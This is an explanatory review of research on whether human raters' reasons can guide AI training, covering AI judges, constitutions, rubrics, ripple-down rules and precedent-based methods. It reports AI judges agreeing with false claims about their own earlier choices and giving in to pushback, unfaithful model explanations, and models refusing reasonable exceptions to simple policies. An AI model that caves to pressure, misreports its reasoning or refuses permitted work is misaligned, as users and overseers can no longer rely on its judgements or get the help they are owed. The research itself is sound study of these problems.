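These are also the questions on which developers would most like to know people's reasons. The person who scored the answer about Kanye West might have called it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Each reason could have been the real cause of the rating it explained, and the answer may well have been both balanced and evasive. But neither reason would have predicted the same person's judgement on the other occasion.

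### Whether AI judges escape the problem

Some developers replace human raters with AI judges, so Wu tested them too. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of responses and explained their choices. Wu then replied as though the model had picked the other response and asked why that one was better. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it in at most 1.5 per cent of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 per cent of cases. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 had called one response "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred this response, the model agreed and praised it for directly addressing the user's request.

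The comparison with people is not quite fair, because each model's first answer was still in the conversation, whereas the human participants relied on memory. Wu therefore repeated the test with the models first answering with only a letter and no reasons. Four models became significantly worse at detecting the false choice. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 51.7 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent. Six models still detected it almost every time.

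The models did much worse under pressure. When Wu stated their choice correctly but told them that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model gave in 91.4 per cent of the time. This shows a tendency to agree rather than a failure to keep track of the choice. The fifteen models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 but none of the strongest available by late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

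None of these tests shows what caused a model's first verdict, and other research gives reason to doubt that models can report those causes accurately. Wu cites a paper by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful explanations in models' written reasoning. Wu also cites work by Lindsey in which researchers inserted a concept into models' internal processing, and even the best models detected it only 20 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 and Claude, acting as judges, were far more sensitive than human raters to the order of the responses. A judge that chose a response because it came first, but explained the choice by the response's clarity, would be making the same mistake as the shoppers with the stockings.

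The causes of an AI judge's verdicts are easier to investigate than those of a human rater's, though. A researcher can remove only the bulleted list from the sympathetic reply and run the judge again with no memory of the first attempt. The researcher can also reverse the order of the replies or repeat the test hundreds of times, whereas human raters would get tired and remember their earlier answers. AI judges' explanations may be no more accurate than people's, but developers have less excuse for not checking them.

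### What each use of a reason requires

A reason can help show that a rater took care, even if it is not causally accurate, as long as it would be difficult to write without reading both responses. Length is a poor test of this, because in Wu's experiment the justifications for unnoticed swaps were as long as the genuine ones and took about as much time to write. Developers could instead ask raters to quote the passage that decided the matter, as McDonnell and colleagues did, since a quotation would be easier to verify. They can also test the judgements themselves, which no explanation can do, by repeating some items without telling the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of items, and calculate that 5 per cent would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

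Reasons used as training text need to be sound and to fit the pair of replies. It matters little who wrote them or whether they came after the verdict, as the machine-written reasons of Just and colleagues show. Even general remarks about clarity or conciseness can be useful, and in that study the chatbot learned faster from them than from detailed explanations. False reasons are more dangerous, because a model trained on one like the Lucifer justification would learn to call a reply accurate when it is wrong. Someone should therefore check the facts in a reason before adding it to the training data.

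Reasons must meet a higher standard in an audit, because the auditor wants to know what raters were really rewarding and whether the reward model has learned the same thing. Vague praise is useless for this, and a specific reason is only a hypothesis. In the explainer case, an auditor could replace the promised plan in Response 2 with other text of the same length and tone, and show the new pair to fresh raters. If they still preferred Response 2, the plan was probably not what had attracted the original raters. The auditor could then score both versions of Response 2 with the reward model. If the score dropped sharply without the plan, the model would have learned to reward something that the raters had praised but did not care about.

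## Constitutions and rubrics built from people's reasons

A principle in a constitution has to work for requests that the people it came from never saw. Developers can get such principles by asking people what rules an AI system should follow, by having a language model guess the rules behind people's choices, or by having it rewrite the reasons raters gave as principles. Only the last method depends on those reasons being good evidence, and it is worth using only if it works better than the other two.

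In 2024, Huang and colleagues asked people directly what principles AI should follow, using a method called Collective Constitutional AI. As Bell and colleagues describe it, participants proposed principles and then voted on some of the proposals. Participants in PRISM, the dataset in which people score chatbot replies, also described the principles that AI should follow whatever the task. They did this before talking to any chatbot. One participant wanted AI to be friendly and uplifting, to avoid vile or unethical responses, and to remember from past conversations what the user liked.

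People who answer such a question are not explaining a judgement, so they can't be wrong about what caused it. Their answers may still be poor predictors of their later judgements, because they had no specific case to think about when they answered.

Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues published in 2025, needs no statements from raters. A language model reads a prompt, two responses and the label showing which one the rater preferred, and proposes principles that would explain the choice. The researchers then keep the principles that best predict the labels in the whole dataset.

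The complaint about "a flurk in my glooben" shows how much guesswork goes into inferring a principle from a rater's choice. The choice fits "give complete answers", "name the words you do not understand" and "do not sound dismissive" equally well, but the rater's explanation supports only the last. The three principles could favour different replies to the next user.

### How a reason becomes a principle

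In their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, Bell and colleagues start from the written justifications in HelpSteer2. They give a language model the prompt, both responses and the justification, and it rewrites the justification as one or more principles. They instruct it to capture the large ideas and not to refer to the specific things the rater discussed. In the explainer case, this step drops the user's request for an in-depth explanation.

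Next, software converts each candidate principle into a list of numbers, so that candidates with similar meanings have similar lists. It then groups the candidates by similarity, which produced 622 clusters. A language model summarises the five candidates nearest the centre of each cluster as a single principle, again with instructions to leave out contextual details. For example, if five raters praised outlines, each in reply to a different kind of request, their reasons would contribute to one principle that mentions none of the requests.

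Finally, a language model applies each summarised principle to the labelled pairs. It says which response fits the principle better, or that the principle is irrelevant to that pair. The principle's score is

correct predictions / (relevant pairs + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator stops a principle from being selected because it was right about one or two pairs, but it also favours broad principles over precise ones. Suppose that "give an outline when the user asks for an explanation" is relevant to 20 pairs and right about 18, while "give an outline" is relevant to 1,000 pairs and right about 650. Their scores are 18/29, or 0.62, and 650/1,009, or 0.64. The broad principle scores higher, although it is wrong 35 per cent of the time and the precise one 10 per cent.

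Only half of the final constitution comes from raters' reasons. Bell and colleagues took five principles from HelpSteer2's justifications and five from PRISM's general statements. They could not score the general statements against labels, because those statements are not about any particular pair of responses. Instead they chose the clusters whose statements were closest in meaning, as a rough sign of consensus.

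They added the general statements because raters seldom comment on dangers that well-behaved chatbots already avoid. A keyword search supports this. Words about fairness appeared in 0.7 per cent of HelpSteer2's justifications and 11.5 per cent of PRISM's statements. Words about safety appeared in 2.5 per cent of the justifications and 10.7 per cent of the statements.

### Did the reasons make the constitution better?

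Bell and colleagues compared their ten principles with ten they produced from HelpSteer2's labels using the inverse method. They showed both lists, in random order, to 51 people in the United States.

| What people compared | Preferred the grounded list | Preferred the inverse list | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which they wanted for themselves | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population | 40 | 10 | 1 |
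| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Acceptability to people with different values | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |

People clearly preferred the grounded list, but this doesn't show that the reasons raters gave were what led to their choices. The participants never saw those choices or reasons, and a person can like a principle without knowing where it came from.

The survey does not show that the reasons helped, because the list that drew on them also included principles from general statements, while the other list came entirely from labels. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the researchers would have had to compare ten principles from reasons with ten from labels.

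Participants' comments suggest that the general statements explain much of the preference for the grounded list. Everyone who wrote that they valued safety, ethics or fairness preferred that list, and HelpSteer2's raters rarely mentioned these subjects. The inverse list is almost entirely about style, and several of its principles repeat a preference for detail or structure in slightly different words.

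Factual accuracy was the most common theme, appearing in 37 per cent of people's explanations of their personal preference. Yet when another 50 people rated principles one at a time, the principle about factual accuracy ranked only tenth out of twenty. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. Compton's account of how people justify conclusions suggests a simpler explanation, that participants who saw both lists were describing how they differed. Only the grounded list included accuracy. The participants' comments are also stated reasons, and may depend just as much on context as the raters' reasons do.

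People who rated single principles gave the grounded ones slightly lower scores, on average, than the inverse ones on all nine questions, including personal agreement and clarity. Most of these differences were too small to be reliable.

Bell and colleagues also trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution. The two versions scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (62.4 and 62.1 per cent) and social bias (42.3 and 42.7 per cent). On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of the grounded model's responses and 37 per cent of the inverse model's. That is a large improvement, but only the grounded list includes an instruction to avoid harmful information, which a developer could have added without reading any raters' explanations.

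### What a filter based on labels can catch

Scoring principles against labels removes some false reasons. Suppose raters often praise a reply's examples, but examples neither affect their choices nor correlate with anything that does. The reply with better examples will then win about half the time, so a principle about examples will score about 50 per cent. Researchers can discard it in favour of higher-scoring principles without knowing how the raters made their choices.

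A false reason can still predict raters' choices well if the feature it names usually accompanies the real cause. Suppose that raters care only about length, and that the longer reply wins 70 pairs out of 100. Suppose also that the longer reply has the clearer outline in 90 of the 100 pairs. The reply with the clearer outline then wins 63 of those 90 pairs, plus 3 of the 10 in which it is the shorter one. "Give a clear outline" therefore predicts 66 of the 100 choices, compared with 70 for length. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people name plausible causes, raters will often name features that do accompany good replies, and these are the false reasons most likely to pass a test of how well they predict choices.

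The filter also removes true reasons. The rater in the flurk case may really have disliked the snarky tone, but few pairs of chatbot replies differ in snarkiness, so a principle about it would score low. Because the researchers pool everyone's labels, a reason that is true of one rater but not of most others will probably fail too.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related filter to rubrics that a language model writes from labels, without any human reasons. The model sees a request, the preferred response and the rejected one, and lists criteria that separate them. Some are explicit requirements, such as using fewer than two paragraphs, and others are general qualities, such as original expression. The same model then compares the responses again using the rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric if the model picks the preferred response.

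When a request has only two responses, this is a much weaker test than Bell and colleagues' scoring, because the rubric is checked only against the choice it was written to explain. A knowledge engineer would likewise learn very little from checking a pathologist's rule only on the patient who prompted it.

The rubrics were still useful for training. A reward model trained on them averaged 70.1 per cent across a group of benchmarks, compared with 57.7 per cent for the same base model when it wrote and applied rubrics without this training. The trained system has to write each new rubric from the request alone, so these results are better evidence than the filter. But AI systems had picked the preferred response in much of the training data, so the results do not show that the rubrics capture people's reasons.

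Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of filter in *CDRRM*. They call the factors behind their rubrics "causal", but an AI judge inferred those factors by comparing preferred responses with rejected ones, and nobody changed a factor to see whether the preference changed. The filter also reveals little about any single criterion. When the researchers deleted one or two criteria at random from existing rubrics and retrained a reward model, its accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of 95.65 per cent. Many criteria were evidently redundant, so a rubric can predict a choice correctly even if several of its criteria played no part in that choice.

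### Criteria that experts write in advance

People's criteria predict choices much better when people write them for a single request and before seeing any responses. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,147 difficult pairs of responses from existing datasets. For each request, two annotators independently wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria that a good response should meet, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The researchers hid the responses from the annotators to prevent post hoc bias. AI judges then compared the responses without a rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves and with the human rubric.

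| AI judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards a reply that asks for the rate, while the model's rubric checks the arithmetic and so rewards a reply that assumes 3 per cent. Even with only two human criteria, Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent using a full rubric it wrote itself, so length does not explain the human rubrics' success.

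The gap is probably smaller for ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues chose hard pairs. In many of them the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric.

The annotators' criteria let most judges predict other people's choices more than 80 per cent of the time, which is good evidence that people can state norms with predictive value. But the annotators were saying what one particular request called for, which they could do without knowing anything about what caused their own preferences. They were not explaining a judgement they had already made.

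Developers may not need people to write the criteria. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, had a language model compare preferred and rejected responses from HelpSteer3 and propose criteria that told them apart. Their system learned a weight for each criterion and which kinds of request it suited, and the researchers added new criteria for pairs that the system still got wrong or that were hard for it. Using six criteria selected for each request, an AI judge scored 82.8 per cent on RubricBench, compared with 83.1 per cent using the human rubrics and 59 per cent using rubrics it wrote itself.

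HelpSteer3's raters had explained their choices in writing, but this method used only the choices. It may have had an advantage on RubricBench because some of the benchmark's pairs also come from HelpSteer3, although Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with the test. The human rubrics still scored clearly higher on safety, at 92.5 per cent against 83.8. Everyday comparisons may contain too few dangerous requests to teach a system when to refuse.

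Expertise also matters in medicine. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models' rubrics for health conversations lacked the detailed, clinically grounded criteria in physicians' rubrics, and that models wrote better ones when shown rubrics for similar requests. But two rubrics can be worded differently and still rank responses the same way. *Rubricon* (2026) therefore scores the same responses with both kinds of rubric and checks how closely the rankings agree.

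### Criteria from the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which people gave their reasons after judging. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 requests about topics people disagree on, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each request, they ranked four responses and explained the ranking. They then rated ready-made criteria for a good response and could write their own.

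In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these criteria into a public dataset of 986 requests, with about 15 criteria for each. A shorter version keeps up to four criteria per request that people rated highly and that do not conflict, though even these can be hard to satisfy together. For a parent who wants to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", one criterion is that the model should use a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones.

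To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the requests. When two responses scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, whether or not they had taken part in the original survey. The criteria matched the crowd's average ranking more often, in about 75 per cent of comparisons, because averaging smooths out individual disagreements. The criteria therefore seem to express expectations that many people share. However, the researchers pooled everyone's criteria, so the test does not show how well one person's criteria predict that person's choices.

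The criteria did worse on the original responses, matching the crowd's ranking in only 58 to 61 per cent of comparisons, when guessing would have matched half. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly, because the responses differed and a language model had rewritten one of the new ones to meet some of the criteria. Still, the match was low given that people had rated or written these criteria just after ranking the original responses. Either people left out much of what had influenced them, or the scoring combined and applied their criteria badly.

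### From one conversation to a general rule

OpenAI also used the survey to propose changes to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that this figure partly reflects the model's training on human preferences, not just the text of the Spec.

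The researchers focused on the disagreements. In one procedure, a researcher read participants' answers and drafted changes to the Spec, and a model checked whether their explanations supported the intent of each change. In another, a model drafted the changes and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to people's. The researcher noticed things that the automated procedure missed, such as how participants wanted a model to treat an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read the answers of millions of people.

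Both procedures turn remarks about particular conversations into general rules, the step Compton and Jansen objected to. OpenAI concedes that deciding when such remarks support a general change is "not an exact science". It says researchers would have to ask people about the proposed change and its effects to be sure, which OpenAI had not yet done.

A general rule also leaves a lot for the reader to decide. This helps explain why Clifford and colleagues found only 73 per cent agreement between an AI judge and a simple counting procedure that used the same principles, which came from the inverse method. The researchers averaged their results over three datasets and six sets of models. On pairs not used to choose the principles, the AI judge picked the response that people had preferred 64.5 per cent of the time, and the counting procedure 60.7 per cent. The counting procedure had scored 69.5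 per cent on the pairs used to choose the principles, so it lost almost half of its advantage over guessing on new pairs.

The question about the boiling point of ethanol shows how the two methods can give different results. Bell and colleagues' inverse list includes three principles that apply here: answer the specific request directly, give a detailed and well-explained answer, and use clear structure with elaboration. The bare figure satisfies only the first, so counting principles would favour the long explanation by two to one. An AI judge would probably choose the bare figure, because it can infer what the user wants. That restores some of the context missing from the principles, but nobody could have predicted the choice by reading the list.

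Clifford and colleagues similarly argue that some of an AI judge's accuracy comes from its own unstated preferences rather than the constitution. They also found that models interpret principles differently. When two models both rated a principle as relevant to a pair of responses, they differed in more than a quarter of cases on which response it favoured. The same model, asked again, gave a different answer in about a fifth of cases.

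Part of the problem was poor wording. Clifford and colleagues had a model discard weak principles early and rewrite borderline ones using cases where those principles had succeeded and failed. Accuracy then rose to 64.6 per cent for the counting procedure and 65.5 per cent for the AI judge, and the two methods agreed 78 per cent of the time. Examining failures helped here, as it did when engineers gathered exceptions from cases for expert systems.

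These figures do not measure how much losing context reduces accuracy. Some raters disagree with each other, and some would label the same item differently a week later, so no list of principles could predict all of their labels.

### What people choose and what they endorse

Instead of inferring principles from people's reasons, a developer could show people a principle and ask whether they accept it. But their answers may depend on the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the well-known finding that people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate", although the two are the same. They add that raters can mean different things by the same word. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. All three would approve the principle that AI should be helpful, but they would disagree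 about what it requires.

People easily approve of general principles. In Bell and colleagues' survey, all twenty principles averaged more than 4 out of 5 for personal agreement. One asks for a clear, focused structure, and another puts natural expression above "rigid structural constraints". Few people object to either, partly because hardly anyone favours rigidity, but a developer can't learn from their approval how much structure a reply should have. In one study, even philosophers' support for a principle shifted with the order in which they had read the stories, though this didn't happen in a larger study.

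Defenders of constitutions can reply that a constitution may express the standards people want to be held to, even if it doesn't describe what influences their judgements. A manager who tends to favour tall candidates can sincerely want a rule that hiring should ignore height, and the rule is needed because the manager's past choices didn't follow it. Similarly, raters who are drawn to long replies may still want chatbots to be concise.

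On this view, it does not matter much if people are wrong about what caused their judgements, as long as they would stand by the norm they state. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly describes one of the Spec's purposes as giving people a public reference point they can use to understand, criticise and help improve the company's approach. A document can do that without accurately describing anyone's psychology.

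But if a constitution is supposed to express what people endorse, scoring its principles against their labels is the wrong test. Suppose raters usually choose the longer reply. "Avoid unnecessary length" would then predict their choices badly and be dropped, even if every rater would endorse it on reflection. Testing principles on new choices can show how well they describe people's preferences, but a developer who wants norms that people accept has to ask for their agreement. Bell and colleagues say that their method's scores are not expressions of support, because the people who supplied the reasons never saw the resulting principles. They recommend that the people affected discuss and ratify any constitution before a developer uses it.

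People who ratify a principle also need to see the replies it would produce, including some they might dislike, because models may interpret the same wording differently. Someone who approves of clear outlines, shown an outlined answer to the ethanol question, could accept it as a drawback of the rule or ask for an exception.

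## Collecting norms case by case

Ripple-down rules, the method that grew out of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, consist largely of exceptions. An expert looks at one case at a time and gives a reason only when the program gets a case wrong. The reason has to name a feature that separates this case from an earlier one. It does not have to describe how the expert reached the verdict, so the method can use a reason that is wrong about what led to it. Someone who likes clear outlines but asks for an exception for the ethanol question is doing what Compton wanted pathologists to do.

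### How the method works

The program keeps its rules in a tree that starts from a default conclusion, such as "nothing abnormal". When a rule applies to a case, the program tests that rule's exceptions. When it does not apply, the program tries the next rule at the same level. The last rule that applied supplies the conclusion. Richards describes how an expert extends the tree:

1. The program runs a new case and shows its conclusion.
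2. The expert accepts the conclusion or replaces it with the right one.
3. If the expert replaces it, the program brings up the cornerstone case that prompted the faulty rule.
4. The expert picks at least one feature that distinguishes the new case from the cornerstone case.
5. The program adds a rule with that feature as an exception to the faulty rule, and stores the new case as the exception's cornerstone case.

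Richards illustrates this with animals. The expert first sees a frog, which croaks and reproduces in water, and writes the rule that croaking animals are frogs. The expert then sees a leopard, which has black spots, growls and suckles its young, and writes the rule that animals with black spots are leopards. The third animal croaks, reproduces in water, and has black spots and short back legs. The program calls it a frog, but the expert says it is a toad.

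The program now shows the expert the frog. Both animals croak and reproduce in water, so neither feature can separate them, but the short back legs and the black spots can. If the expert picks the legs, the tree looks like this:

- If the animal croaks, it is a frog.
  - Exception: if it has short back legs, it is a toad.
- If it does not croak but has black spots, it is a leopard.

The expert may really have recognised the toad by its warty skin, which is not in the record. The rule still works as long as croaking animals with short back legs are usually toads. If the expert had picked the black spots instead, the program would have called the next spotted frog a toad, and the expert would have had to add another exception. But a poor reason does limited damage. The program tests the exception only on animals that croak, so the mistake could not have affected the leopards.

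Many cases need several conclusions. A toad is also an amphibian, and a patient can have both a thyroid problem and high cholesterol. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* (Kang, Preston and Compton, 1998) describes a version that allows for this. A new rule could apply to many stored cases, and there may be no single feature that separates the new case from all of them. The program therefore shows the expert one stored case at a time, and the expert chooses features that separate the new case from it. After each choice, the program drops the stored cases that the chosen features exclude. It stops when the rule no longer applies to any stored case that needs a different conclusion.

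### An invented norm about medicine doses

In an invented example, a company wants to know when its AI assistant should tell people how much of a medicine to take. The assistant refers them to a pharmacist by default, and a rater corrects its decisions.

| Invented case | What the program would do | The rater's correction | Feature the rater picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult with a headache asks how much of an over-the-counter painkiller they can take in a day | Refer the user to a pharmacist | Answer from the information on the packet | The medicine is available over the counter |
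| A parent asks the same question about a small child | Answer from the packet | Ask for the child's age and weight first | The patient is a child |
| An adult who has just written that they see no point in going on asks how much would be dangerous | Answer from the packet | Withhold the figure and offer help | The user expresses hopelessness |

After three cases, the norm is to answer questions about over-the-counter medicines, with exceptions for children and for users who express hopelessness. Each part comes with the case that explains why it is there.

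In the third case, the rater could have picked a different feature, because this user, unlike the one with the headache, also asked for a dangerous amount. A rule based on that feature would also have made the assistant withhold information from someone who had taken a double dose by accident and wanted to know whether to worry. One or both features might have influenced the rater. We can find out which makes the better rule by showing the rater the case of the accidental double dose.

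Suppose that, in the same example, a desperate parent asks how much of the painkiller would be dangerous for their child. The program tests the exception for children first, so it asks for the child's weight. The rater would correct this at once, but the assistant would already have replied. Pathologists could learn from mistakes more safely because they checked the program's comments before the laboratory sent them out. A developer collecting norms about dangerous requests therefore has to invent the hard cases in advance.

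### What happened in pathology

The largest body of evidence comes from Pacific Knowledge Systems, an Australian company that sells the method to laboratories. Lecture slides from the University of New South Wales, also titled *Ripple-Down Rules* like Compton and Kang's book, describe a very large private pathology practice whose pathologists built their own rule bases. The pathologists added 16,558 rules in 353 hours, or about 77 seconds per rule. The software interpreted 6,302,456 cases, about 380 for each rule added. The slides give an error rate of 0.2 per cent, but with a question mark beside it.

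*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix by Compton, explains that adding a rule is quick because the pathologist has already noticed something in the data that calls for a different comment. The pathologist only has to select that feature on the screen and sometimes add another. A larger rule base does not seem to slow this down. Richards reports that adding a rule still took about a minute when there were already thousands, whereas engineers extending a conventional system need more and more time to check that a new rule does not disturb the old ones.

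According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, more than 90 sites use the company's software, with over 800 rule bases that produce more than 28 million patient reports a year. More than 80 per cent of patient-specific reports go out without a person checking them. The largest rule base has about 16,000 rules. These figures come from the company's website, and a footnote discloses that Compton owns a small share of the company.

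Other firms have used the method outside medicine. By 2006 a supplier to the supermarket chain Tesco had apparently written hundreds of thousands of rules for recommending products. Researchers at IBM used ripple-down rules to clean up Indian street addresses and compared them with a commercial tool and two methods that learned from examples. All four did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, but ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from all over India. The appendix suggests that the rules reflected people's understanding of what an address should be, while the learning methods were statistical. If so, the reasons people gave for particular cases were predictive well beyond those cases.

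Commercial use shows that the method is practical, but is weaker evidence that it is better than the alternatives. In all but one of the industrial applications Compton knew of, someone who had already worked with ripple-down rules had promoted them. The laboratory figures also lack a comparison group, such as pathologists who wrote general rules for the same reports.

### How good a reason has to be

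Kang, Preston and Compton tested how much the method depends on the quality of the expert's reasons. No human expert would build the same system dozens of times with reasons of varying quality, so they simulated experts. Their three datasets were chess positions, tic-tac-toe positions and thyroid cases from GARVAN-ES1. For each dataset, a learning program called Induct derived rules from all the cases, and these rules served as the simulated expert.

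This gave the researchers something that studies of people lack. They knew exactly which conditions had produced each of the simulated expert's verdicts, so they could control how much of the true reason it gave. They compared three levels of expertise:

- An expert with full expertise gave all the conditions that had produced the verdict.
- An expert with partial expertise gave only one of those conditions, chosen from the features that separated the new case from a stored one.
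- An expert with no expertise picked a separating feature at random.

The verdicts were the same at every level, so only the reasons differed. The researchers repeated the process with the cases in nine random orders and tested each finished system on the last quarter of the cases.

Systems built from full or partial reasons had error rates comparable to those of rules Induct learned directly from the same training cases, although Induct did slightly better when it had many cases. Systems built from random reasons did clearly worse. The random expert also had to do more work. For one rule on the thyroid data, it had to compare the new case with 19 stored cases before the rule was narrow enough. Kang and colleagues ran no statistical tests and describe the differences only in general terms.

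So a reason can leave out most of what produced a verdict and still be good enough, because later cases reveal what is missing. Some reasons can even be wrong. The simulated experts often had no true condition that separated the two cases, and then they too picked a feature at random. But most reasons must be relevant, meaning that the feature they name tends to go with the same verdict in other cases.

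The experiment did not include an expert who errs as people often do, by repeatedly citing the same respectable feature rather than choosing one at random. The family doctors who prescribed cholesterol drugs, for instance, overstated the influence of family history. The method would probably still recover from this error, because the doctor's own verdict on a later patient would contradict the rule and prompt an exception. But the doctor would have to make more corrections than someone whose reasons were accurate.

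The simulated experts also never changed their minds. The person who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 would keep adding exceptions that cancelled each other out. Ripple-down rules can work fairly well even when an expert's reasons are bad, but they depend heavily on the expert judging the same case the same way each time.

### Criteria that change during grading

People who evaluate AI systems had a version of this problem when they tried to write down their criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks on a language model's output. The model had to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. The practitioners graded some of its answers as good or bad and chose criteria for the checks.

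The practitioners' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. Another rule concerned hashtags, and one participant said of it, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". The researchers describe a catch-22, in which people need criteria to grade answers but have to grade answers to find out what their criteria are.

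Compton and Jansen would have expected this, because they think people form a criterion for the case in front of them. A simpler possible explanation is that the practitioners had never done this task before and learned what the model could do. Some of the changes look like lowered expectations. Someone who relaxes a criterion because the model keeps breaking it has adapted the norm to the model, so a developer who collects norms from a model's replies may end up with norms that those replies already satisfy.

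One practitioner twice marked an answer as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Ripple-down rules could encourage this, because the program shows people their earlier verdict every time they depart from it. An expert should be able to say that the old verdict was wrong, but the pure form of the method never changes or deletes a rule. Richards mentions later versions that allow this, and reports experiments in which deleting old knowledge was very effective when conditions had changed.

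With later tools, people look at examples before writing criteria. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which helps people derive scoring criteria by comparing outputs within the same score and across different scores. This is similar to how a pathologist compares a new case with a cornerstone case. But Attune's rules have to cover every input, and they become more complex as the data becomes more varied.

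### Policies and precedents

*PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a system in which members of a group propose and revise policies by discussing concrete cases. It addresses two problems that knowledge engineers would recognise. People often propose a policy because of one case without discussing how it would apply to others, and they often do not share the case that prompted it. Storing that case as a cornerstone case would help with the second problem, but the first requires new cases.

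In PolicyCraft, members of the group write the cases themselves. *Botender* (2025) extends the idea to communities that are designing a chatbot together and generates the cases automatically. The cases are meant to provoke disagreement and show where the bot's instructions need work. A tool like this might have generated the case of the desperate parent in the medicine example before a real parent wrote in.

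Courts in common-law countries have worked this way for centuries. A judge has to follow earlier decisions unless the new case differs in a way that matters, and the judge's explanation of the difference guides later courts. Chen and Zhang's *Case Law Grounding* (2023) applies the idea to AI. A person or a language model finds similar past cases, selects some as precedents and uses them to decide the new case. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) looks more generally at using legal rules, principles and methods to design safe and ethical AI systems.

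*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) develops the comparison by drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein argues that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on the outcome of a case and on a narrow reason for it, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. In the medicine example, one rater might believe that adults have a right to any information they ask for, and another that an assistant should always protect people from harm. They could agree to make an exception for a user who expresses hopelessness, even if neither could accept the other's principle.

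The main objection is that any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so we cannot tell from the cases alone which differences matter. Sunstein accepts that judges need some theory to choose between analogies. To find out which differences matter, researchers at the University of Washington took questions from an online legal advice forum and asked legal experts which AI reply they preferred and what would change their minds. If an expert said a user's age mattered, a language model wrote versions of the case with users of different ages, and members of the public judged those.

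Caputo objects that the experts decide which differences matter before the public has any say. He would rather have a model vary the cases freely, or generate them from principles the public has chosen, and let people discuss which differences matter. He wrote most of the essay in spring 2024, before anyone had trained a model on the Washington cases, and has since begun working with the team.

Ripple-down rules let whoever made the correction choose which difference between cases the new rule will use. This avoids a separate panel of experts, but that person can still pick a convenient difference. The judges whose written reasons left out the defendant's traits could have done this too, by basing a new rule on a legal difference. The rule would seem sound until a less sympathetic defendant made the same legal argument. A judge would then have to accept the rule's verdict or find another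 difference, and a growing list of odd exceptions might reveal that the stated differences were not the real reasons.

### Recent tests with language models

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested whether people's reasons for making exceptions help language models make similar ones. They gave 303 people in the United States ten simple policies, each with a case that broke it to some degree. In one, a friend asks for flour for a birthday cake and says not to spend more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of those who saw this version, 92.3 per cent would buy the flour. Most language models, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that are no longer current, almost always refused.

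The researchers then trained two models further, either on people's yes-or-no decisions or on decisions with explanations. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between how often the models refused an exception and how often the people did.

| Further training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Decisions only | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Decisions with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
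| Decisions with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations helped GPT-4o much more than bare decisions did, even though it was given only 50 explanations per scenario, compared with 303 decisions. For Gemini, bare decisions worked slightly better. The comparisons for GPT-4o are rough because the set of scenarios was not the same in every condition. Models trained on explanations about one policy also came closer to people's judgements about quite different policies (last row), which is the most encouraging result for anyone who collects reasons. But because the explanations were used as training text, nobody can identify the rule the models learned or correct it.

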